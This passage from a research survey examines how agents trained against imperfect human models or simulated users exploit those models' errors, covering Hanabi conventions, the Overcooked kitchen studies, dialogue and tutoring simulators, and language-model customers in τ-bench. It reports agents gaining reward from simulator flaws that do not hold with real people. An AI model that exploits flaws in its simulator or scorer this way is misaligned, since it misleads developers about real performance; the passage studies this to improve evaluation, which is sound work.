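Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, describe how this can happen in Hanabi. During training, a best response to the clone may invent conventions that no human player has used. The clone has never seen these conventions, so its reactions to them are arbitrary. If an odd hint happens to make the clone play slightly better, training reinforces the hint. The same hint means nothing to real players, and Hu and colleagues expect it to confuse them. They may abandon their usual play or even quit because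 their partner seems to make no sense.

Researchers disagree about whether a policy will always exploit a model's errors. Dann and colleagues write that a powerful optimiser will inevitably find and use a simulator's smallest inaccuracies, and that a model can be right 99% of the time yet fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) write in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. The second view better fits the condition for a ranking error, because an error can reorder policies only if the agent can reach it and it changes the return by more than the difference between the competing policies.

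Ross and Bagnell note, however, that where data are scarce, a model may make a situation look much better than it is, which encourages the learned policy to go there. Errors in the other direction drive the agent away. The trained agent therefore tends to spend more of its time in situations the model overrates than in those it underrates.

#### Testing on a second model

A second, independent model would catch the problem if the error were pure noise, but not if both models are wrong in the same direction. With pure noise, five new occasions at the counter that looked best would give an estimate that is right on average, because they weren't used to choose that counter.

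*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited, noiseless data. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line as its strength increases from 0 to just below 1, then falls steeply to zero at 1. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at 0.99, the line's root mean squared error is under 6% of the peak benefit. Yet an analyst who relies on the line would choose strength 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the peak and the true benefit is zero. A line fitted to a second dataset would be identical, so checking the choice against it would not reveal the error.

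The same effect appeared in a more realistic simulation about assigning refugees to cities. By design, no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard analysis, which predicts each person's chances of employment in each city and optimises the assignment, still estimated gains of around 60%. A human proxy that shares the human model's mistakes can likewise repeat a ranking error instead of exposing it.

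### States nobody recorded

In a state missing from the recordings there is no p̂ at all, so the ranking depends entirely on the network's default output.

Suppose the partner stands next to the abandoned dish in a position that never occurs in the recordings, and one of the six actions would pick it up. A network that spreads its probability evenly gives that action 1/6, so leaving the dish seems worth about 1.7 and the agent carries it. A designer who assumes a fully competent partner would set the probability to 1, so leaving the dish would seem worth 10 and the agent would leave it. Neither ranking is based on data about what people do in this position. The network's ranking happens to be right if the true probability is 0.5, but it would be wrong if the probability were 0.9.

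The direction of the mistake also depends on the type of game when the model assigns equal probability to every action in unfamiliar states. In a cooperative game, a partner who acts at random is close to useless, so unfamiliar states look bad and the agent avoids them. It may miss good strategies, but it mostly stays where the model has data. In a competitive game, an opponent who acts at random is easy to beat, so unfamiliar states look attractive and the agent has a reason to steer towards them.

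This problem also affects cooperative agents, because the model's default is rarely exactly even. Yang and colleagues warn that computing a best response gives the agent an incentive to explore states unlike those of human pairs and exploit the model's biases there. The more unrecorded states there are, the more likely it is that the network's arbitrary output in one of them will be favourable.

### Why the best predictor may not give the best policy

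The model with the lowest prediction loss need not produce the best policy, because an error that is harmless in one place can change the choice of policy in another. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but is perfect for choosing actions. Similarly, the recordings often show a cook shuffling about while waiting for soup. A clone can lower its loss by predicting the shuffling well, but no delivery depends on it.

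Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem *objective mismatch* in their paper *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Designers fit the model to maximise likelihood but use it to maximise reward. In their test, a controller had to balance a pole on a cart. It planned its moves with a learned model of how the cart and pole respond, and earned a reward of 176. The researchers then adjusted only the last layer of the model's network, about 1% of its weights, searching for values that lowered the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on held-out data improved slightly.

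That experiment shows that two equally accurate models can lead to very different control, but not how often this happens by accident, because Lambert and colleagues searched for the bad model on purpose. They also compared 1,000 ordinary models of the same task. Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert control tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from across the whole range of situations. So accuracy was informative in the region that good policies visit, as the bound would suggest. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship highly nuanced and notes that, from a Bayesian standpoint, learning from one-step transitions is theoretically optimal.

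Yang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with human models. They fitted clones to 20 simulated games of the kitchen task, played by an artificial stand-in for a person. One clone began from random weights and another from the weights of an agent that could already cook. Their cross-entropy losses on new kitchens were almost identical. But the first clone, paired with a copy of itself, completed no deliveries in any of the five test kitchens, while the second came much closer to the stand-in's score.

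People do nothing on about 55% of steps because the game runs fast, and the first clone achieved its low loss largely by predicting too much waiting. Despite the clone's low loss, an agent trained as a best response to it did worse with the stand-in than an agent trained only with itself.

#### Fitting the model for the decision

If likelihood is the wrong target, a designer can use *decision-focused learning*, which fits the model to improve the decisions it leads to. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues tried this on records of human behaviour in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019). In a security game, a defender divides limited resources among several targets, and an attacker then picks one to attack. Their motivating case is protecting wildlife from poachers.

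Their first example has three targets, all equally important to the defender, who can guard one at a time. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The best plan is to guard each of the first two half the time and never guard the third. An estimate of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is 25% too high for the first two targets and gives the third no value, but it still leads to the best plan. An estimate that is only slightly too low for the first two and slightly too high for the third leads to a worse plan.

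The main test used data from earlier experiments in which people played the attacker, with 44 games on 8 targets, 44 on 24, and 30 to 45 recorded attacks per game. The conventional method trains a network to predict the attacks by minimising cross-entropy, then computes the best defence against the predictions. The decision-focused method computes the defence during training, estimates how well it would have protected the targets, and adjusts the network to improve that estimate.

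The decision-focused model predicted less accurately than the conventional model, with a cross-entropy 2% to 20% higher on test games, but it produced better defences in most settings. When Perrault and colleagues varied the number of attacks per training game, its largest advantages in the defender's expected utility were 28% with 8 targets and five attacks, and 66% with 24 targets and a single attack. In further tests with simulated attackers, they found that it produced better defences because its errors were smaller on targets that mattered a lot to the defender's result and larger on the rest, while the conventional model's errors were unrelated to a target's importance.

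The advantage for 8 targets was only borderline statistically significant, and the conventional method did better there with fewer than 10 training games. With simulated attackers, the conventional method caught up as data increased, since a model that is accurate everywhere is also accurate where it matters for choosing a defence. Perrault and colleagues also had to estimate how attackers would have responded to a defence that nobody had tried. They did this by assuming that guarding a target reduces its appeal according to a simple formula. No comparably simple formula describes how a cook responds to an unfamiliar partner over 400 steps.

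*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) finds a similar result for AI assistants. It compares six user simulators using 351 real sessions. The simulator that reproduced users' behaviour most faithfully was not the one whose ranking of assistants best matched the ranking from real users.

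## Have simulated users misjudged dialogue systems and AI assistants?

Simulated users have often made a system look better than it turned out to be with real people. There is much less evidence that they rank two systems in the wrong order, mainly because few researchers have tested more than one with real people. The two failures need separate evidence because a simulator that overrates every system by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

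### Booking a flight with three simulated users

*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) fitted three user simulators to the same 697 dialogues. The dialogues came from 97 people using four automatic systems to book flights, hotels and hire cars. The simulators exchange abstract moves instead of words, so "I want to go to London" becomes a move that provides London as the destination.

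The simplest simulator, the bigram model, bases the user's reply only on the system's last move, and produces each reply as often as people gave it after that move. The Levin model allows only replies that make sense after the system's move. For instance, when the system asks for the date, one probability determines whether the user supplies it, and others determine how many further details the user adds. The Pietquin model extends the Levin model with a user goal, such as a particular trip, and simple representations of the user's memory and satisfaction.

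The agent had to establish the origin, the destination, the date and the departure time. Each of these could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. On each turn the agent could request any combination of the four items, or confirm them explicitly ("Did you say London?") or implicitly ("Flying to London"). It lost 1 point per turn and earned 20 for completing the booking with all four items confirmed.

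The agent learned by Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each turn it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ, set at 0.9, gives later rewards less weight, and the learning rate α shrinks as the agent revisits the same choice. The estimates settled within 100,000 training cycles for each simulator, and running a million cycles did not change the strategies.

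To compare strategies, Schatzmann and colleagues gave each dialogue 25 points for every item the system obtained and another 25 for every item it confirmed, then subtracted 1 point per system action. The maximum is a little under 200. The best of the four handcrafted systems averaged 108.2 with real people. The strategy learned with the bigram model averaged 129.9 when it talked to that same model, but only 62.9 when it talked to the Pietquin model.

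The strategies learned with the Levin and Pietquin models did not have this problem. All three strategies did about equally well with the bigram model, so a designer who had only that model would have had no sign that one of them was poor.

In a small-scale case of model exploitation, the bigram strategy failed because it often confirmed an item implicitly without asking anything. In the recordings, people often spoke after a turn that contained an implicit confirmation, so the bigram model does too. It can't learn that "Flying to London" on its own may get no answer. The other two simulators usually stay silent after such a turn, so the strategy wastes turns waiting for a reply.

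All three learned strategies also had a fault that no test on these simulators could reveal. They opened by asking for all four items at once, and on average they requested over 90% of the unknown items in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the handcrafted systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expect real callers who face so many questions to cause more recognition errors and hang up more often, but none of the simulators models these effects. Testing a policy on a simulator it was not trained with can expose errors specific to the training simulator, but not errors that both share.

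The comparison with the handcrafted systems is also uneven, because their score of 108.2 came from dialogues with people, while the learned strategies were scored with simulators. Schatzmann and colleagues therefore ran a check that used only real dialogues. For each of 643 recorded dialogues, they measured how closely the system's actions matched a learned strategy. An action scored 1 if the strategy ranked it first in that state, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the dialogue's similarity was the average of these scores. If a strategy is good, dialogues in which the system acted more like it should have earned higher scores.

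Similarity and score were most closely correlated for the Pietquin strategy (0.28), followed by the Levin (0.21) and bigram (0.16) strategies. This order fits the tests across simulators. The correlation of 0.16 is above the usual threshold for statistical significance with 643 dialogues, which is roughly 0.08. Schatzmann and colleagues call it insignificant because they use a threshold of 0.195, the usual one for about 100 dialogues. Even the correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. The recordings also can't show what happens when a system asks four questions at once, since none of the four systems did so. Off-policy evaluation, a more careful way of using old recordings to judge a new policy, has the same limitation.

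A simulator's goals also influence the agent. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulated users for restaurant search. In their data, two thirds of the goals were requests for information and one third were reservations. The agent favoured the information task, especially early in training, so they added reservation goals until the two were equally common. They also warn against comparing success rates from different simulators. A system can score low with a demanding simulator but do better with people.

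### A tutor trained on random answers

When data are scarce, a more realistic simulated user is not necessarily more useful for training. *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning* (Ai, Tetreault and Litman, 2007) used 130 dialogues between 26 students and a program that teaches physics. After each answer, the program could give strong feedback, such as "This is great!", or weak feedback that left open whether the answer was right. The aim was to choose the feedback that kept students sounding certain.

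Ai and colleagues compared three simulated students, all of which reused recorded answers. The realistic one gave correct or incorrect, certain or uncertain answers in the proportions recorded for each question and type of feedback. The restricted random one gave these four types of answer with equal probability. The totally random one picked any recorded answer, whatever the question. They generated 40,000 dialogues with each, learned a policy from them, and ran each policy for 500 dialogues with the realistic simulator. They then counted the dialogues that exceeded a certainty threshold that the original program would pass half the time.

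| Simulator used for training | Dialogues above the threshold (of 500) | Common test states that were also common in training |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 222 | 70.1% |
| Restricted random | 390 | 76.3% |
| Totally random | 192 | 65.2% |
| None (original program) | 250 | – |

Ai and colleagues attribute the result to how well each simulator covers the possible states. A state consisted of whether the last answer was correct and what share of answers had been wrong so far. The recordings contained no examples of 25.8% of the possible states. The realistic simulator seldom enters these states, so the agent gets little practice in them. The restricted random simulator visits the states more evenly. The totally random simulator also explores, but it answers 90% of questions wrongly and spends its time in long sequences of corrections that rarely occur in the test.

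No student tried any of these policies, so the experiment doesn't show which would suit students. The test used the realistic simulator, which gave the policy trained on it an advantage, yet that policy did worse than the original program. The agent that trained there could also have learned the winning policy, so, leaving chance aside, the best policy for that simulator would have scored at least 390. The training therefore failed to find a good policy for its own simulator. Poor coverage could explain that failure.

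As Ai and colleagues describe it, the restricted random simulator gives the same mix of answers after strong and weak feedback. An agent trained with it should learn nothing about which kind of feedback helps, so it is unclear why its policy did so well. The advantage also depended on the measure. The policy passed the threshold most often in all four combinations of state description and reward that they tried, but its average share of answers that were certain was significantly higher in only one.

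### Language models as customers

A large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text, can simulate a user from a written instruction, without recordings of the task. This avoids the shortage of data, but the simulated user can still be inaccurate. Meshi and Goldman (2026) point out in *ConvApparel* that developers train most of these models to be helpful assistants, so it isn't surprising that they are bad at playing imperfect, easily frustrated users.

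Two studies have put people in place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. Each task gives the customer an instruction, such as to return an item. The agent looks up and changes records, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 airline and shop tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, and the highest was 77.8%.

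The simulated customers were too easy to serve. Turns of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3% of people's turns and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier gave details only when asked and took eight turns, while GPT-4o gave the details in full sentences and finished in three.

Simulated users that behaved more like people did not reliably give more accurate success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between success rates with simulated and human users across the levels. The gap was 8.1 percentage points when Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the users, the same as the gap between separate groups of people. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 out of 100 on their overall index of how closely simulated users resemble people, while GPT-5.1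 scored 73.5 and had a gap of 17.2 points.

Better instructions didn't easily fix this either. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. The gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

Even the human figure of 63.6% depends on the automatic check. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes.

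Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Before involving people, they ran all 115 shop tasks with four models as the customer. Changing only the simulated customer moved the agent's success rate by almost 9 points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A published difference of that size between two agents would be weak evidence that one is better if they had been tested with different simulators.

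The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%. Within each level, the agent's success rate with participants in the United States differed from its rate with simulated customers by an average of 15.1 points. The overall averages were closer, at 45.2% with participants and 50% with simulated customers (a figure fixed by the choice of tasks), because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks with 60% simulated success.

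Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues selected them. They ran each task five times and used the same runs to set its level. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing all five times. Choosing tasks the agent failed five times therefore favours those where it was unlucky, much as choosing the option with the highest estimated value favours lucky ones (the optimiser's curse). This selection effect does not explain the 21-point shortfall at the 60% level as easily.

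The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between human and simulated results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

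Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who worked from the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's mistakes in carrying out requests, and might neglect how it handles people who misunderstand a task or follow it only in part.

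These errors all misstate an agent's level of success, but they could also change how two agents rank. A simulator that makes hard tasks look harder and moderate tasks look easier would favour an agent that is strongest on moderate tasks. Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether this happens. Zhou and colleagues repeated some runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found a similar ranking of simulators, but that doesn't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. They recommend that people complete a smaller set of tasks with several agents, and that researchers report whether the order of the agents stays the same.

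### Do simulators rank assistants correctly?

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether simulated users rank nine assistants in the same order as people do. The study collected 909 conversations from 107 people, who chose either a maths problem to work through with an AI tutor or a document to write with an assistant's help. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations and rated the assistants.

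The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Dou and colleagues calculated it mostly over 27 groups, formed by splitting each assistant's conversations by the difficulty of the problem or the type of document. They also gave the correlation over the nine assistants, the figure that matters to someone choosing between them.

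| Simulated user | Tutoring, 27 groups | Tutoring, 9 assistants | Documents, 27 groups | Documents, 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Profile of interaction style | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Full profile | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

A profile describes one real user and can cover how they interact (message length, how often they ask for clarification), how they write, and what they know or want from the document. Profiles made the simulated messages more lifelike and raised the correlation over the 27 groups. For tutoring, the best correlation, 0.77, is close to the 0.83 that GPT-4o achieved when it rated the real conversations, so simulating the users lowered the correlation only a little. For documents, the figures are 0.70 and 0.89.

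The ranking of the nine tutors was good even without profiles. Its correlation of 0.97 means that only two pairs of neighbours had swapped places. Adding the interaction profile lowered the correlation slightly, but a few swaps among nine tutors are enough to produce such a difference.

The document rankings look much worse, but people barely distinguished most of the assistants. They gave seven of the nine average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, from 51 conversations each. The other two, both small Phi-3 models, received 7.45 and 5.92. An ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the differences, was at least 0.86 for the simulators in the table. So the simulated users recognised the clearly bad assistants. They failed to reproduce the order of the near-equal ones, but such mistakes matter little, and another group of people might not have reproduced that order either.

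These results may make the simulator look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to stand in for. The profile of interaction style includes how the person expressed emotion. If a poor assistant had annoyed the person, the profile could include signs of that annoyance, which could then affect the simulated conversation. A developer testing a new assistant has only profiles from other conversations, which would not contain those signs.

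Even so, a simulated tutoring conversation with the interaction profile cost only 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one. Developers can probably rely on such a simulator to rule out clearly inferior tutoring assistants. Using it as the reward in training demands more of the simulator, because training repeatedly selects changes that raise the score, and the nine assistants in this test had not been optimised against it.

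### How simulated shoppers react to an unfamiliar assistant

A simulator is most useful for training if it still behaves like a person when the assistant changes. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Meshi and Goldman's account, describes a test of this devised at Google. The researchers recorded 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes. Without telling the shoppers, they sent about 80% of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. People reported more frustration and less satisfaction with the bad assistant.

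Meshi and colleagues compared three simulated shoppers built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a written instruction. The second also received the three most similar recorded conversations as examples at each turn. They fine-tuned the third, training it further on the recordings to predict what the shopper would write next.

For the main test, they gave the second and third simulators only conversations with the helpful assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both reacted much as people had, showing more frustration, asking for more clarification and accepting fewer recommendations. The simulator with only an instruction largely stayed polite and patient. The simulator that looked up examples also adapted to the helpful assistant when given only conversations with the bad one.

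This is encouraging, because it shows that a simulator can extrapolate sensibly to at least one kind of behaviour missing from its data. The simulators were still far from human in other ways. A classifier told simulated conversations from real ones with 99% accuracy, and a simple program using only single words and pairs of words reached 92%. But a difference in vocabulary need not affect which assistant is better, just as a model that mispredicts a cook's idle shuffling may still lead to the right policy.

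A language model rated how frustrated each shopper was, and its ratings correlated at only 0.17 with people's reports of their own frustration. Ratings by other people who read the conversations were no better, correlating at 0.12. The test therefore compares how frustrated simulated and real shoppers appear to an outside reader.

Training an assistant with a simulator would also test the simulator more severely than this experiment did. The researchers designed the bad assistant without reference to the simulators, but reinforcement learning pushes an assistant towards whatever behaviour the simulator rewards, and the simulator's reactions to that behaviour may be the least like a person's. Meshi and colleagues leave open how lifelike a simulator must be to train a good assistant.

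### Training on a simulator, then testing on people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, carried out that missing step for general-purpose assistants. They trained several identical copies of a small language model, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. Each conversation lasted up to five turns, and the reward was the average of the scores that two other language models gave it.

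The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user. For the learned simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on real users' messages in WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. They then tested each assistant with several simulators, including a second learned one trained on later conversations with other versions of the chatbots. The scores below are out of 100.

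| Simulator used in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Finally, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants. For at least five turns, they saw both replies side by side and chose the better one. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player. Both 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above 50%.

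A 20-point gain with the role-player corresponded to no measurable gain with people. The role-player's scores were strikingly wrong about the size of the improvement, but they didn't clearly reverse the ranking. People rated the first two assistants about equal and preferred the third, which was ahead by a meaningless 0.2 points with the role-player. The main failing of the role-player's scores was that they didn't distinguish an assistant people preferred from one they didn't.

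The learned simulators came closer, since both ranked the preferred assistant first by a clear margin. Suh and colleagues suggest testing on unfamiliar simulators as a practical substitute for some human trials. However, both learned simulators also showed a gain of about 12 points for the assistant trained with the role-player, which people did not notice. The scoring models may explain some of that gain. Training and these tests used the same scoring models, so an assistant that learned to get high scores from them would score well with any simulated user.

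The choice of simulator mattered more as conversations grew longer. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the learned simulator to one trained with a role-player that opened with real messages. When they tested both with the learned simulator, the first assistant's lead grew with each turn. The lead stayed flat when they tested with the role-player, whose tidy follow-up questions never became harder. The choice of simulator also mattered most in open-ended work. On WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, training with the learned simulator instead of the basic role-player raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, but made no significant difference in maths or programming.

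Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player. They opened each conversation with a real user's message and added descriptions such as "Be Impatient", which raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one on WildBench from 55.4% to 61.3%. Training with the learned simulator gave 68.4%. A larger role-player model brought no significant gain, while a larger learned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. People did not test these variants.

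The experiment doesn't show that a learned simulator would work as well with scarce data, because WildChat is far larger than the kitchen or tutoring recordings. WildChat also covers a wide range of ordinary requests, which suits a writing assistant. Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers included UserLM-8B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on WildChat users. This training did not enable it to play a customer with a detailed brief. It resembled people less than most of the general-purpose models did, gave out nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per turn as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

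Suh and colleagues propose judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it performs with people, instead of by how closely its messages resemble people's. This measure is direct, but it requires a new human trial for every simulator.

Some newer designs also take the reward from the simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simulated user that writes a first-person assessment of each reply, and trains an assistant on those assessments. A real user's satisfaction is closer to what a designer wants than an outside judge's score, so this could help if the assessments are accurate. But the assistant could gain reward from errors in the simulator's opinions as well as in its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate conversations as a user would, and found that its ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the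 scale for overall performance and 55% for resemblance to a human.

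## Does training against an imperfect model still help with real people?

In two separate trials in the kitchen game, agents trained against a clone scored higher with real people than agents trained only with copies of themselves (self-play). The advantage was smaller than simulations had suggested, and it is still unclear how much of it came from the clone's resemblance to people. The first trial was part of the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, which also tested the agents in simulation.

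### Clones that got stuck

The clone received a hand-picked summary of the kitchen in 64 numbers, with separate entries for pots at each stage of filling and cooking. The agents had unlimited practice, so they received a complete description instead.

Carroll and colleagues split the recordings between the clone and the proxy, so each had only six to nine games per kitchen. They trained five versions of each model, then picked one clone and one proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher. They wanted to imitate the usual situation, in which a clone plays a little worse than the people it copies.

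In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones scored about as well with their own copies as an average person did. They scored much lower in Forced Coordination and in Counter Circuit, where the best plan is to pass onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it. A shortage of recorded games can't fully explain the lower scores, because Counter Circuit had 15 and Cramped Room had 16.

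The clones also got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. If a memoryless clone's surroundings haven't changed, it will produce the same action probabilities at the next step. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three or more steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on the clones' behaviour.

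### What the error cost in simulation

Carroll and colleagues had each agent play 400-step games with the proxy. They compared the clone-trained agent with two kinds of agent trained without human data. One kind learned through self-play, and the other through population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another and altered copies of the best regularly replace the worst.

Both kinds of agent did very well with their training partners and far worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the clone when it was used directly as an agent. The agent trained against the clone did better than either kind.

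It still fell short of an agent trained against the proxy itself, for which the training partner and the test partner were identical. If π_proxy is that agent's policy, π̂ the policy trained against the clone, and H′ the proxy, the shortfall is

J(π_proxy, H′) − J(π̂, H′)

This measures the return lost to model error, using the proxy in place of a person. It probably understates the loss with real people, because the difference doesn't include the effect of mistakes that the clone and the proxy share.

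### A planner caught in loops

Carroll and colleagues also tried planning, in which the agent searches ahead through possible sequences of actions instead of learning from practice. The search was so slow that they could run it in only two kitchens, for 100 steps at a time.

One planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing the partner's move. Paired with a copy of itself, it did better than self-play agents paired with copies of themselves. Its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because it planned as if its partner would move efficiently. Giving a planner the proxy's exact policy restored much of the performance. But when Carroll and colleagues gave the planner the clone's policy and tested it with the proxy, the two often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

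The loops probably arose largely because Carroll and colleagues, to keep the search manageable, made each human model always take its most likely action. This can turn a tiny error into the largest possible one. Suppose the partner is standing in front of the serving counter. The clone gives a probability of 0.51 that the partner leaves and 0.49 that it stays, and the proxy gives the reverse. The total variation distance between them is only 0.02. Without randomness, the clone always leaves and the proxy always stays, so the distance is 1.

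A planner using the clone would wait a step for its partner, the proxy, to leave. The proxy stays, so nothing in the kitchen changes and the planner makes the same plan again. If the proxy had kept its randomness, it would have left after about two steps on average. A planner with the proxy's exact policy would have predicted the obstruction and gone another way.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning had practised with a clone that sometimes left and sometimes stayed, so it had experienced both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that planning is always more fragile than learning. A planner that allowed for all the partner's likely actions might have coped, but it would have needed too much computation.

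### The trial with 60 people

Each of the 60 participants played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, found that scores differed significantly between the three kinds of agent (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent outscored the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and by population-based training (p < .01).

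The result against self-play depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of about 300 games after inspecting them. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would break it. With the uncooperative games restored, the overall F fell to 4.10 and the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). The advantage over population-based training remained (p < .01). The paper also gives p < .01 for the overall test on the restored data, but an F of 4.10 with 2 and 250 degrees of freedom corresponds to about .018. The uncooperative games arguably should be included, since an agent released to the public will meet people who test its limits.

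Results for individual kitchens are weaker still. A conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens.

The differences between kitchens fit the quality of the clones. The clone-trained agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor. It did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where it outscored pairs of people. In the other starting position, reinforcement learning had gone badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. Carroll and colleagues speculate that clone quality explains the differences, but five kitchens are too few to separate the effect of a poor clone from whatever else makes a kitchen difficult.

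The agents' habits help explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually kept to one direction for a given part of the task and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's choice when carrying onions.

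### Why people narrowed the gap

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy because people learn. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always moved right and then down, even if somebody was standing in the top right corner and the path down and then right was clear. Participants learned this and kept out of the corner. The proxy couldn't learn, so tests with it underestimated how well self-play agents would do with people. The clone-trained agent had fewer odd habits to work around, so it gained less from a partner who could learn.

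Two other differences could also have narrowed the gap. The clone-trained agent had an advantage in simulation because its training partner closely resembled the proxy. The two tests also used different agents, because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the trial and reran only the simulations.

Game scores may not show this kind of learning. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one episode of the kitchen game to the next, while people paired with an AI agent kept scoring about the same. The agent could do most of the work alone, so the scores may have stayed flat even if its partners were learning.

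### A second trial with less data

Strouse and colleagues repeated the comparison with 114 people in their own version of the game. They recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had. Each participant played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams with the clone-trained agent delivered more soup than teams with the self-play agent (p < .001).

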